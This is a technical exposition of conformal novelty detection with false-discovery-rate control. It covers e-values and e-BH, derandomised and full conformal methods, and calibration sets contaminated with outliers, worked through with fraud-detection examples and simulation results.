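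Power is another matter. Suppose the bank has 49 calibration frauds, so u1 cannot be lower than 0.02. Of its legitimate payments, 5% look somewhat like known fraud and have u1 = 0.5, while the other 95% have u1 = 0.02. If u0 is unrelated to u1 among legitimate payments and the calibration set is large, two fraudulent payments might compare like this:

| Fraudulent payment | u0 | u1 | Ratio | Integrative p-value |
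|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known kind | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.0009 |
| New kind | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0022 |

The p-value of the familiar fraud falls by a factor of about 11. The p-value of the new kind of fraud more than doubles, because some legitimate payments resemble known fraud and now rank ahead of the new kind.

Liang and colleagues derive a rough rule that the weighting helps in large batches if the average u1 of inliers is at most 1/log(n1 + 1), where n1 is the number of calibration outliers. With 50 calibration outliers, the limit is about 0.25. A user can check this on the available data, but the derivation assumes that future outliers resemble the known ones. If every future outlier had the minimum u1, the rule would require every inlier to have the minimum too, in which case the weighting would change nothing.

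The known outliers can also help choose between models. Liang and colleagues train many models and keep the one with the largest difference between the median score of the known outliers and that of the calibration inliers pooled with the new input. Shuffling the inliers and the new input does not affect this choice, so the p-values remain valid. In their simulations, computing p-values with every model and keeping the model with the most alarms instead pushed the false-alarm rate far above the nominal 10%.

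Automatic selection can also correct a score that separates outliers from inliers well but in the wrong direction, giving the outliers less extreme values. In one simulation with 1,000 features, every one-class model tested had this problem, so even the best had no power with ordinary conformal p-values. Liang and colleagues' method could reverse the sign of the score and detected many of the outliers.

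On real data, they compared their method with the best of six one-class models and the best of six ordinary classifiers, both picked with hindsight. On a set of animal photographs, with hamsters and guinea pigs as inliers, the method had fairly high power for every mix of labelled data and sometimes beat both. On two medical data sets, it had less power than the best ordinary classifier, though a user would not have known in advance which classifier that was.

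These experiments drew the labelled and test outliers from the same collections, so they do not measure the loss of power when the type of novelty changes. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, warn that outdated outliers can also lead to a poor choice of model. For a bank mainly worried about a kind of fraud it has never seen, using old cases may therefore reduce power overall.

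### Conditional calibration

The ratio behind each integrative p-value depends on the payment being tested and on the calibration set, so the payments in a batch effectively have different score functions. The proof of PRDS therefore fails, and nobody has shown that BH controls the FDR with integrative p-values, although it did in all of Liang and colleagues' experiments.

They obtain a guarantee from conditional calibration, a general technique developed by William Fithian and Lihua Lei. The difficulty in bounding the FDR is that the number of alarms, R, depends on the p-value of the inlier in question. Conditional calibration replaces R with a guess that does not depend on which member of the inlier's pool is the test input:

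1. For each test input i, add i to the calibration set and recompute the p-values of the other test inputs. Set the p-value of i to zero, run BH on the batch, and let Rᵢ be the number of alarms.
2. Put i on a provisional list if its real p-value is at most αRᵢ/m.
3. If the provisional list has at least Rᵢ entries for every i on it, flag the whole list.
4. Otherwise, prune the list at random. Draw a number εᵢ between 0 and 1 for each entry, find the largest R for which at least R entries have εᵢ ≤ R/Rᵢ, and flag those entries.

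This works because, if an inlier i is pooled with the calibration inputs, Rᵢ is the same whichever member of the pool is i, and the p-value of i is still valid given only the pooled set. The probability that i enters the provisional list is therefore at most αRᵢ/m. If the final list has at least Rᵢ entries, i adds at most 1/Rᵢ to the false discovery proportion. If the list is shorter, with R entries, pruning keeps i with probability R/Rᵢ, so its average contribution is R/Rᵢ × 1/R, which is again 1/Rᵢ. Multiplying 1/Rᵢ by the probability of entering the provisional list shows that the expected contribution of i is at most α/m. Summing over the m − m1 inliers gives the usual limit of π0α.

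Suppose three inputs are on the provisional list, with guesses of 3, 3 and 5. The third guess exceeds the list's length, so pruning is necessary. All three inputs survive if the third input's random number is at most 3/5. If that number is 0.7 and the other two are 0.2 and 0.5, only the first two inputs survive.

For the basic method, this takes little computation because the models do not need retraining. In simulated batches of ten inputs, about half of them outliers, conditional calibration was often nearly as powerful as plain BH and usually well ahead of the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. When conditional calibration involves pruning, however, the same batch can produce different alarms on different runs.

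Liang and colleagues also offer a cross-validated version that uses all the labelled data for both training and calibration. It had more power in their simulations, but guaranteeing FDR control by conditional calibration requires retraining models for each test input.

### Novelties that cluster

Novel inputs often arrive in groups. If most fraud occurs between two and four in the morning, the bank should perhaps accept weaker evidence for payments in those hours. It can do this by dividing each p-value by a weight that is larger where novelty is more common. But if the bank learns the weights from the test batch, the weighted p-values are no longer exchangeable and the standard FDR proofs fail.

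Sun and colleagues solve this by pairing each test input with a reference input. They set aside these m partners, called the mirror set, in addition to the training and calibration data. The method computes an ordinary conformal p-value for each test payment and for its partner, then divides both p-values by the weight for the test payment's time of day. Whichever has the smaller result wins the pair.

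If the test payment is an inlier, it and its partner are equally likely to win. The number of partners that win with a value of at most t therefore indicates how many inliers win with such a value. The procedure finds the largest t for which

(1 + number of partners that win) / (number of test inputs that win) ≤ α,

counting only wins with values of at most t, and flags the winning test inputs.

The weights can depend on the batch as long as swapping any test payment with its partner would not change them. For example, the bank could take the smaller p-value in each pair and give more weight to hours in which these smaller p-values are unusually low. Sun and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most α when the weights meet this condition.

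Because of the "1 +" in the formula, the ratio is at most 0.10 only when at least ten test inputs win, even if no partner wins. At α = 0.10, the shortest possible nonempty list therefore has ten entries. More calibration data cannot reduce this minimum, whereas in ordinary conformal BH they can reduce it to a single entry. The method suits batches with clusters of novelties and is a poor choice for finding one or two isolated cases.

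It also assumes that inliers remain exchangeable with the reference data once their side information is known. If legitimate night-time payments tend to score higher than daytime ones, they will too often outscore partners drawn from all hours.

Sun and colleagues add a way to choose between models without labelled outliers. They count the alarms each model would raise after reassigning the two values in each pair. If a pair probably contains a novelty, they give the smaller value to the test input. Otherwise, they assign the values by coin toss. The count therefore does not depend on which input in a pair was really the test input. The user can keep the model with the highest count and still have the FDR guarantee.

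### Novelty in the relation between variables

Sometimes individually ordinary measurements form an unusual combination. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bicycle-rental scheme whose use peaks at about 8:00 and 18:00. A number of rentals that is normal at 8:00 could be a clear anomaly at 3:00. The null hypothesis here is that the number of rentals, given the hour, has the same distribution as in the reference data.

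A simple score is the difference between the actual number of rentals and a model's prediction for that hour. But an error of 100 rentals may be common at rush hour and very rare at night. If 20% of all calibration errors are larger than 100, a night-time error of that size has a p-value of about 0.2, even if only 0.2% of night-time errors are that large.

Localised methods give more weight to calibration inputs from similar hours. In this example, the weighted share of errors at least as large as the new one would be about 0.002. That share is not a valid p-value, because the weights depend on the new input's hour. *Conditional Testing Based on Localized Conformal p-Values* (2025) corrects this by centring the weights on a randomly chosen point near the new input instead of on the input. Few calibration inputs are close to any particular point, so the localised p-value can have less power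 than an ordinary one when the calibration set is small.

Wu and colleagues make two changes. They use the local share as a score and rank the new input's share among those of the calibration inputs, which makes the p-value valid for the same reason as in the integrative method. They also use the test inputs to estimate what is normal at each hour. Because some of those inputs may be novel, the method adjusts their weights using a classifier's estimate of how the test data differ from the reference data. The classifier must satisfy the same shuffling condition as in AdaDetect.

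Wu and colleagues prove that, if the adjustment is accurate, the extra data make the local estimate converge faster. The p-values no longer have the PRDS property, so they use conditional calibration to control the FDR. A modified version also uses the data to choose how wide a range of hours counts as similar.

The guarantee still holds only on average over all hours. Localisation makes errors from different hours more comparable, but it does not guarantee the false-alarm rate at three in the morning. The FDR theorem also requires the hours to have the same distribution in the calibration and test data. It would not apply if the calibration data came mostly from the daytime and the test data mostly from the night. Wu and colleagues report, however, that the FDR stayed under its limit in experiments with some shifts of this kind.

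## Conformal e-values and the e-BH procedure

Most of the detectors described so far randomly split the reference inputs into one set for training the score and another for calibrating it. Suppose a bank has 1,999 legitimate payments, and two analysts each pick 999 of them at random for calibration. They use the same type of detector on the same batch, but one may flag a payment that the other passes, because their trained scores and highest calibration scores differ. Both lists have the same FDR guarantee, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

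The natural remedy is to repeat the analysis with many splits and combine the evidence. *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values* (Bashari, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) does this by replacing p-values with e-values, which remain valid when averaged.

### Why p-values average badly

The p-values that one payment gets from different splits are dependent, and the average of dependent p-values may not be a valid p-value. Suppose an inlier's first p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. Its second equals 0.1 minus the first if the first is below 0.1, and equals the first otherwise. The second p-value is then uniform too, but the average is 0.05 for 10% of inliers, while a valid p-value would be 0.05 or less for at most 5% of them.

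Doubling the average p-value always restores validity, but it greatly reduces power. If a payment has a p-value of 0.001 in nine splits and 0.5 in the tenth, the doubled average is about 0.102, so BH at α = 0.10 can never flag it, despite the strong evidence from the other nine splits.

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expectation is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It behaves like the payoff from a one-unit bet against the hypothesis at fair or worse odds. For example, a bet that pays 20 if a valid p-value is at most 0.05, and nothing otherwise, has an expected payoff of at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the hypothesis because they are rare when it is true, with a probability of at most 1/20 of reaching 20.

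An average of e-values is still an e-value, however they depend on each other, because the expectation of an average is the average of the expectations. If a payment has an e-value of 500 in nine splits and 0 in the tenth, its average is 450, so the bad split lowers the average by only a tenth.

### e-BH and its proof

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced e-BH, a version of BH for e-values. It sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least m/(αk), and flags the inputs with the k largest e-values. With m = 10 and α = 0.10, the thresholds for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 100, 50 and 33.3.

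| k | kth largest e-value | Limit m/(αk) | At or above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | no |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | yes |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 | yes |
| 4 | 12 | 25 | no |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | no |

If the other five e-values are all below 1, they also fail, and e-BH flags three inputs. Running BH on the reciprocals of the e-values gives the same list.

The proof that e-BH controls the FDR is much shorter than the proofs for BH. If e-BH flags R inputs, each flagged input i has an e-value eᵢ of at least m/(αR), so 1/R ≤ αeᵢ/m. Each flagged inlier adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, and therefore

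FDP ≤ (α/m) × (sum of the e-values of all inliers in the batch).

The expectation of that sum is at most m − m1, so the FDR is at most α(m − m1)/m, or π0α.

This argument holds however the e-values depend on one another. BH needs PRDS or some substitute because a p-value's guarantee applies to thresholds fixed in advance, while BH picks its threshold from the data. For e-BH, the inequality 1/R ≤ αeᵢ/m holds in every possible outcome, so it doesn't matter how the data determine R.

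The proof requires only that each flagged e-value meets the limit for the final length of the list. An investigator can therefore drop alarms for any reason and keep the guarantee, provided the remaining e-values meet the stricter limit for the shorter list. Wang and Ramdas point out that p-values do not allow the same freedom. If alarms based on p-values are dropped in this way, the FDR bound under positive dependence is α(1 + log(1/α)), which is 0.33 at α = 0.10. Small errors in e-values also have little effect on the e-BH bound, which rises by 5% if the inliers' e-values have expectation 1.05 instead of 1.

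### Conformal e-values from repeated splits

A user can convert any p-value into an e-value, for instance with the formula p^(−1/2) − 1, but conformal p-values give weak e-values. With 999 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, becomes an e-value of only 30.6. In a batch of 1,000 inputs at α = 0.10, e-BH could flag inputs with that e-value only if there were at least 327 of them.

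Bashari and colleagues build a stronger e-value directly from the scores. For each split, they run a version of BH at some level α_bh to find a score threshold t. An input that scores below t gets an e-value of 0. Any other input gets

(1 + n) / (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ t).

For example, if n = 999 and three calibration scores are above the threshold, every input whose score is above it gets the value 1,000/4 = 250. Each input's final e-value is the average of its values over the splits, and applying e-BH at level α to these averages produces the list.

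They set α_bh to α/10, which generally worked well in their experiments, though other values sometimes gave more power. A smaller α_bh gives fewer inputs a positive e-value but makes those e-values larger, so the effect on power is hard to predict. Suppose a batch has 1,000 inputs, with n = 999, α = 0.10 and α_bh = 0.01. For the threshold to fall below even one calibration score, it must also fall below about 100 test scores. If fewer test scores are that high, the threshold lies above the whole calibration set, and an input gets an e-value of 1,000 in each split where it outscores every calibration input. A list of 20 requires average e-values of at least 500, so each of the 20 must outscore every calibration input in at least half of the splits.

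The proof of e-BH uses only the sum of the inliers' e-values, so an individual inlier's e-value may have an expectation above 1 as long as the expected sum is at most m. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) calls such e-values "relaxed"; they are also called compound e-values. For one split, the sum is (1 + n) × V/(1 + U), where V is the number of inliers in the batch with scores above the threshold and U is the number of calibration scores above it. The supermartingale argument for conformal BH shows that V/(1 + U) has expectation at most (m − m1)/(n + 1), so the expected sum is at most m − m1. This holds for any α_bh fixed in advance.

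Some splits produce better models than others, and the user can give those splits more weight in the average. A split's weight may depend on the scores of its calibration and test inputs, but not on which scores belong to which group. Bashari and colleagues guess the share of novel inputs in the batch, take the corresponding number of highest scores from the combined set, and compare their mean with the mean of the rest using a t-statistic. The split's weight is the absolute value of this statistic, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. A bad guess reduces power but does not affect the FDR guarantee.

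### What averaging does to stability and power

Bashari and colleagues tested a version that learns its scores from the batch, as AdaDetect does. Each simulated data set had 2,000 reference inputs and a batch of 1,000, of which 100 were novel. The novel inputs differed from inliers in five of 100 features. They analysed the same data 100 times with new random splits and recorded how often each decision changed.

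With ten splits per analysis, decisions varied less than with ordinary AdaDetect, and the average FDP stayed below the target of 0.10. Averaging found more novel inputs than a single split when they were far from the inliers, because true detections recurred across splits and false ones mostly did not. When the novel inputs were close to the inliers, true detections varied across splits nearly as much as false ones, and averaging lost power.

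Increasing the number of splits from one to 30 made the results steadily more stable. When the novel inputs were clearly separated, it also raised power, though a single split analysed with e-BH found fewer novel inputs than AdaDetect. When signals were weak, more splits could reduce power. Weighting helped most when the models differed in quality. On four real data sets, with ten models (five random forests and five support vector machines), t-statistic weights gave more power and more stable decisions than equal weights.

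Averaging removes only the variation caused by the split. Two analysts with the same 1,999 payments will now mostly agree, but an unlucky set of payments can still give both of them too many false alarms.

### Novelty detection without a split

A split also leaves less data for each task. With 150 reference inputs, a batch of 200 and α = 0.10, the shortest nonempty list BH can return has 14 inputs if all 150 reference inputs are used for calibration, and 27 if half of them are used for training.

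Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, use every reference input for both training and calibration. In the simplest version, they train one score on the reference data and the test batch together, without telling the training algorithm which set each input came from. They then compute e-values as above, with all n reference inputs as the calibration set and the usual "+1" in the threshold. Training treats reference inputs and test inliers alike, so their scores are exchangeable. If the training algorithm is deterministic, the same data always give the same list.

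For this version, e-BH flags exactly the inputs that BH would flag using the corresponding p-values, so BH is valid here even though full-conformal p-values in general lack PRDS. However, a score meant to model inliers also trains on the novel inputs in the batch and may treat them as normal. A leave-one-out variant avoids this by scoring each input with a model trained on all the others, but it requires training n + m models.

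A more flexible version trains a separate score for each test input. It pools that input with the reference data. The training algorithm must treat all members of the pool alike, but it may use the fact that the other test inputs come from the batch. The user can also choose a different type of model for each input by treating the n lowest scores in the pool as a trial reference set and everything else as a trial batch, then keeping the model that raises the most alarms.

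With different scores for different inputs, there is no common threshold at which to count false alarms, so the supermartingale argument no longer applies. Each e-value has to be valid by itself, and a simple argument shows that it is. Suppose four of the 1,000 scores in an inlier's pool lie above its threshold. The inlier is equally likely to have any score in the pool, so its score lies above the threshold with probability 4/1,000. Its e-value is 1,000/4 in that case and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is 1.

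Each p-value from this version is also valid on its own, but BH can fail to control the false-discovery rate when applied to them. Lee and colleagues constructed a case with three reference inputs, two test inliers and two candidate models, in which the choice of model for each inlier depends on the other inlier. At a target false-discovery rate of 1/2, BH raises a false alarm with probability 3/5. The excess comes entirely from the dependence between the two p-values, which does not affect e-BH's guarantee.

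In their simulations with 150 reference inputs and batches of 50 or 200, the version with one shared score had more power than split conformal detection and AdaDetect at every signal strength. The advantage was larger when 20% of the batch was novel than when 40% was.

They also tested the separate-score version on prompts to language models, using 2,000 benign prompts as reference data and test batches of 80 benign and 20 malicious prompts. The procedure chose among twelve combinations of text embedding and isolation forest. It generally detected more malicious prompts than a split conformal detector that used the best of the twelve, chosen in hindsight.

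### Leave-one-out, cross-validation and bootstrap

Full conformal methods have to train on every new batch. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, avoid this by training only on subsets of the reference data, so the models can be ready before any test input arrives. The leave-one-out method trains n models, each without a different reference input, and uses each model to score the input left out. In their experiments, cross-validation leaves out a tenth of the data at a time. The bootstrap trains on random samples drawn with replacement, and each reference input's score combines the models whose samples did not include it.

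All three methods provide n calibration scores without setting any reference inputs aside. The simpler versions score a new input with one model trained on all the reference data. The "plus" variants keep all the models and compare the new input with each reference input using a model trained on neither.

Neither way makes the p-values exactly valid. Reference inputs help train the models that score other reference inputs, but the new input doesn't help train any model, so it is treated differently from them. Lee and colleagues' leave-one-out variant treats the new input and the reference inputs the same way. Hennhöfer and Preisach describe their p-values as heuristic approximations and do not claim PRDS, so the FDR guarantee for BH does not cover them.

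Their evidence is empirical. They ran BH at α = 0.10 on eight data sets with three detectors. The table shows the results for a nearest-neighbour detector on the four smallest data sets.

| Data set | Inputs in the data set | Power, split | Power, bootstrap "plus" | FDR, bootstrap "plus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 223 | 0.072 | 0.638 | 0.078 |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 0.006 | 0.248 | 0.047 |
| WDBC | 367 | 0.382 | 0.782 | 0.092 |
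| Breast | 683 | 0.347 | 0.770 | 0.081 |

These gains are large because the split leaves so few calibration inputs. On larger data sets, the gains were often small. On Satellite, for example, power with the iNNE detector rose only from 0.344 to 0.351. On WDBC, an isolation forest did slightly worse with the bootstrap than with a split.

The FDR clearly exceeded its target once. On the Musk data, iNNE had an FDR of 0.189 with the simpler bootstrap variant and 0.076 with the "plus" variant. The difference suggests that scoring the new input with a model trained on more data than the calibration models can raise the FDR. A user with a few hundred reference inputs might accept the lack of a proof for this much power, but the "plus" variants are preferable. For users who need the guarantee, the full conformal methods provide it and also use all the data.

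### Recovering the power that e-BH loses

e-BH is valid under the worst possible dependence, and it pays for this when the actual dependence is milder. It also wastes evidence. An e-value of 40 is worth nothing to an input whose limit turns out to be 50, and an e-value of 90 is worth no more than one of 50.

Wang and Ramdas show how a user who knows the distribution of an inlier's e-value can make up for some of this waste by multiplying the e-value by a factor, commonly between 1.3 and 10 in stylised examples. For conformal e-values, the user knows only part of this distribution, namely that each of the n + 1 members of an inlier's pool is equally likely to be the test input.

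Lee and Ren used this fact to combine e-BH with conditional calibration, and Lee and colleagues adapted the method to full conformal e-values. For each test input, they calculate the e-value it would have under each of the n + 1 possible arrangements of its pool. They then lower the e-value in arrangements where e-BH would not have flagged the input and raise it in those where another statistic, such as the input's p-value, is extreme. The new e-value remains valid because its average over the arrangements is no higher than before. With the new e-values, the procedure flags every input it flagged before and may flag more.

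One of their examples has 30 reference inputs and ten test inputs, three of them novel, with α = 10/31. The three novel inputs tie with four reference inputs for the highest score. Each novel input therefore has an e-value of 31/5 = 6.2, below the 10.3 needed to flag three inputs, so neither BH nor e-BH flags anything. A second measurement, which the score ignores, separates the novel inputs from all the reference inputs.

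If one of the three were an inlier, its e-value would be 6.2 in five of the 31 arrangements of its pool and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1. Its boosted e-value would be 31 in the one arrangement where the test input has the extreme second measurement and 0 in the other 30, so the average would still be 1. With boosting, all three novel inputs have an e-value of 31, and e-BH flags them. Boosting lets e-BH flag novel inputs it would otherwise miss in about 28% of random draws of the data. This example was designed to show the effect, and the gain depends on a useful second measurement.

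In Lee and colleagues' simulations with a separate score for each input, boosted e-BH had about as much power as BH with the same scores, although BH has no guarantee of false-discovery-rate control in that setting. BH had slightly more power when 20% of the batch was novel.

Because only m − m1 of the m test points are inliers, e-BH can also gain power from an estimate of π0, the share of inliers. Lee and colleagues divide each e-value by this estimate, much as Storey's correction adjusts BH. They prove that the rescaled values are valid compound e-values, so e-BH still keeps the FDR at or below α.

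### Choosing α after seeing the data

BH loses its guarantee if the analyst changes α after seeing the results. With e-values, the analyst can calculate an error level for every possible list and then choose among them. For the list of the k largest e-values, the level is

α̂ = m / (k × kth largest e-value),

which is the smallest α at which those k inputs meet the e-BH limit. In the table of ten inputs above, the lists of one to five inputs have levels of 0.17, 0.09, 0.08, 0.21 and 0.67. An analyst who has time to investigate four inputs can take the list of four and report 0.21.

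The e-BH proof shows that, for every k at once, FDP/α̂ is at most the sum of the inliers' e-values divided by m. The expectation of FDP/α̂ is therefore at most 1 however the analyst chooses k. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) builds a method on this guarantee for a related problem, selecting candidates, such as drugs, whose unseen outcomes are likely to exceed a threshold. The user specifies how to trade the length of the list against its error level, and the method picks the list that scores best by that trade-off.

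The e-BH procedure can give more than one list only if the e-values differ between inputs. In a single split, Bashari and colleagues' e-value is the same for every input above the threshold, so it gives only one list. Zhu and Simeone instead divide an input's score, which must not be negative, by the average of that score and the n calibration scores. If all n + 1 scores are divided by this average, the ratios average exactly 1, so an inlier's ratio has expectation 1.

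Unlike a rank, this ratio depends on the scale of the scores. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the calibration scores average 0.2, no e-value can be much above 5, and α̂ cannot fall much below 0.2 for any list. To get a lower α̂, the user would have to raise the highest scores relative to the rest, using a formula chosen in advance.

The guarantee protects against an analyst who always flags something. In a batch of inliers, any nonempty list has an FDP of 1, so for this analyst the average of 1/α̂ is at most 1 and the average of α̂ is at least 1. The analyst described earlier, who kept raising α in BH, reported only about 0.5. But Zhu and Simeone cap α̂ at 1, which can break the inequality if the user accepts lists that reached the cap. For example, suppose a single inlier has an e-value of 0 or 2 with equal probability and the user always flags it. The capped levels are then 1 and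 0.5, and FDP/α̂ averages 1.5.

Even without the cap, the FDR can exceed the average reported level. Suppose the reported level α̂ is 0.01 in half of all batches, where no alarms are false, and 0.5 in the other half, where all alarms are false. The ratio FDP/α̂ averages exactly 1, as the guarantee allows, but the FDR is 0.5 and the average reported level is about 0.26. Zhu and Simeone describe the average level as only an approximate bound on the FDR, accurate when α̂ varies little. An analyst who needs a limit on the FDP that holds with a stated probability can use the simultaneous bounds from *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*.

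## When the calibration data already contain novel inputs

All the methods so far, including those based on e-values, assume that every calibration input is an inlier. A bank can rarely be sure of this, because it counts a payment as legitimate if nobody reported it as fraud, and some victims miss the fraud because they never read their statements. Factories have the same problem, since human inspectors can miss up to 25% of certain types of defect (*Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, 2025).

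Novel inputs in the calibration set, called contaminants, usually lower the false-alarm rate, but they can remove most of the detector's power.

### Contaminants in the top ranks

A good score gives contaminants high values, so they rank near the top of the calibration set and raise the p-values of nearly all new inputs. The detector therefore flags fewer inputs, both novel and ordinary.

Suppose the calibration set has 950 inliers and 50 fraudulent payments, every fraudulent payment scores higher than every inlier, and the bank flags payments with p ≤ 0.02. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the bank flags a payment only if at most 19 of them score at least as high. All 50 fraudulent payments score higher than a new inlier, so its p-value is at least 51/1,001 (about 0.051) and the bank never flags it. A new fraudulent payment from the same distribution as those 50 is equally likely to have any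 rank from 1 to 51 among them, and the bank flags it only if it ranks in the top 20, which has probability 20/51, or about 39%. If the calibration set contained only the 950 inliers, the payment's p-value would be 1/951 and the bank would always flag it.

Adding more calibration data would leave the power near 0.02/0.05, or 40%, as long as 5% of the set is fraud of this kind. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) makes a similar point about prediction intervals, which can remain distorted as the data grow.

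In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano prove a general bound. With n0 inliers and n1 contaminants in the calibration set,

false-alarm rate ≤ α − n1/(n0 + 1) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of contaminants that score at or below the detector's threshold. More exactly, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉th smallest calibration score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

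This follows from another rank argument. In the example, the bank flags a new inlier only if its score is among the top 20 of all 1,001. If J of those 20 scores belong to contaminants, the other 20 − J belong to inliers. The new inlier is equally likely to have any rank among the 951 inliers, so its chance of being in the top 20 is (20 − J)/951. Here all 20 scores belong to contaminants, so the chance is zero, while the bound with F = 31/50 is 0.1%.

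Contamination makes the detector conservative whenever F is below 1 − α, meaning that more than a fraction α of the contaminants score above the threshold. At α = 0.02, two of the 50 contaminants would be enough. A score that detects the contaminants even slightly better than chance meets this condition.

Now suppose all 50 contaminants have low scores. Then F = 1, and the bound becomes α(n + 1)/(n0 + 1), or 0.021. Inliers hold all of the top 20 places, so the false-alarm rate is 20/951, which is also 0.021. The 50 contaminants can therefore raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to at most 2.1%, but they cut the power from 100% to 39% if their scores are high. The same factor of 1,001/951 applies at every threshold. It also applies to the FDR limit for BH, because the pooling argument behind PRDS still holds when the contaminants' scores are held fixed.

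BH loses even more power than a fixed threshold does. Suppose a batch of 1,000 payments includes 50 frauds of this kind and α is 0.10. With a clean calibration set, BH flags all 50. With the contaminated set, it flags nothing unless at least ten frauds score above the highest contaminant, or 20 score above the second highest, and so on. The chance that the ten highest of the 100 fraud scores all come from the batch is about 0.06%, and the other cases add almost nothing to it. BH therefore flags no frauds more than 99.9% of the time.

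If the contaminants in the calibration set have the same score distribution as the novel inputs in the batch, then in large samples BH's estimate of the share of false alarms cannot fall much below r/π, where r is the share of contaminants in the calibration set and π is the prevalence of novel inputs in the batch. At α = 0.10 and 5% prevalence, the bank would need to keep contamination below about 0.5% for the estimate to reach α.

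### The reference data define what is normal

The example has 5% fraud in both the calibration set and the batch, as would happen if the bank calibrated on last month's payments without removing the fraud. All the payments, including the fraudulent ones, would then be exchangeable. The batch would contain nothing novel relative to the calibration data, and BH would raise an alarm in at most 10% of batches.

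The guarantee still holds, but as *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) explains, it applies to future inputs from the contaminated mixture. If the calibration set contains a kind of fraud, that fraud is part of what the test treats as normal, even if the bank meant to detect it.

The bank cannot tell from the scores alone whether a strange payment in the calibration set is an unnoticed fraud or a legitimate but unusual purchase, so someone has to investigate. Deleting a legitimate purchase would change the definition of normal.

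### Deleting suspicious inputs without checking them

Deleting the highest-scoring calibration inputs to remove possible novel ones can raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose the bank deletes the top 20 of 1,000 inputs, but the set was clean. A new payment now has a p-value of at most 0.02 if it scores above the 19th highest of the remaining 980, which was originally the 39th highest. An inlier does this with probability 39/1,001, or 3.9%, nearly twice the nominal 2%.

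The error is much worse at small thresholds. A payment that outscores all 980 remaining inputs has a p-value of about 0.001, but 2.1% of inliers score that high. BH relies on these small p-values. In a batch of 1,000 inliers at α = 0.10, it would raise false alarms more than 95% of the time, although the limit is 10%.

*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that trims the top 2% of its calibration scores in this way and uses the p-values for FDR control. It allows a false-alarm rate of up to α + 0.04. The extra 0.04 might be tolerable when flagging every input with a p-value below 0.10, but it is forty times a BH threshold of 0.001.

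Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, describes trimming as conditioning the data rather than purifying them. What remains is a sample of the inputs that pass the filter, some of which may still be contaminants. If a share ε of the original data is contaminated, and the filter keeps a share p_c of clean inputs and p_d of contaminants, the contaminated share of the remainder is

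εp_d / ((1 − ε)p_c + εp_d).

Filtering the calibration data reduces the contaminated fraction below its original value, ε, only if the filter keeps contaminants less often than clean inputs. The filter also distorts the clean data unless an inlier's chance of passing is unrelated to its detector score. Trimming by the detector's own score distorts the clean data most, because it removes the inliers that set the threshold.

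A separate filter can do better. Wang simulated prediction intervals with a target error rate of 10%. When a fifth of the calibration data were contaminants that fitted the model's predictions unusually well, the actual error rate was 12.9%. A filter trained on other, clean data removed nearly all the contaminants by their input features, without using the prediction errors. This reduced the error rate to 10.5%, compared with 10.2% for a clean calibration set. The filters did not help on US census records, where Californians were the clean group and residents of three other states were the contaminants. They kept about 95% of each group, so the contaminated share hardly changed.

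Wang also notes that one generally cannot determine the error rate on clean inputs from contaminated data alone. A user who wants a guarantee after trimming needs outside information, such as a separate sample of inputs known to be clean.

### Label-Trim

Bashari, Sesia and Romano propose checking the suspicious inputs before deleting any. Their method, Label-Trim, works as follows:

1. Rank the calibration inputs by score.
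2. Have a person examine the B highest, where B is the number of checks the user can afford.
3. Remove the ones that turn out to be novel and keep the rest.
4. Compute conformal p-values from the remaining set.

In the example with 50 contaminants, 20 checks would remove 20 of them and raise the chance of catching a similar fraud from 39% to 76%. With 32 checks, the bank would catch every such fraud.

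The method does not treat all inputs alike, because the person checks calibration inputs but not the new one. The proof therefore compares it with an imaginary version in which the new input joins the ranking and the person makes one extra check. An inlier survives a check, so the two versions can differ only by a single contaminant. If B is at most α(n + 1), that contaminant lies above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is at most

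α + 1/(n0 + 1) − E[n1′/(n0 + 1) × (1 − α − F′)],

where n1′ is the number of contaminants that remain and F′ is the share of them at or below the new threshold. As before, remaining contaminants with high scores make the detector conservative.

The theorem covers only 20 checks in the example, but a cruder argument covers any number. If the person checking never mistakes an inlier for a novel input, Label-Trim never removes an inlier. Its p-value is then at least (n0 + 1)/(n + 1) times the p-value from a clean set, which again limits the false-alarm rate to 2.1%. Bashari, Sesia and Romano advise keeping any input whose status is uncertain, since leaving a novel input in the set usually only reduces power.

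They tested the method on six image data sets, with photographs from CIFAR-10 as inliers and images from another collection as novel inputs. Each calibration set had 3,000 images, and the budget was 50 checks. The table gives averages over the six data sets at α = 0.02, with power relative to the untreated contaminated set.

| Calibration set | Power, 1% contaminated | False-alarm rate | Power, 5% contaminated | False-alarm rate |
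|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1.00 | 1.7% | 1.00 | 0.9% |
| Inliers only | 1.10 | 2.1% | 1.67 | 2.0% |
| Top scores deleted unchecked | 1.25 | 2.6% | 2.45 | 4.4% |
| Label-Trim | 1.08 | 2.0% | 1.38 | 1.4% |
| Inliers among 50 random images | 0.82 | 1.8% | 0.41 | 0.6% |

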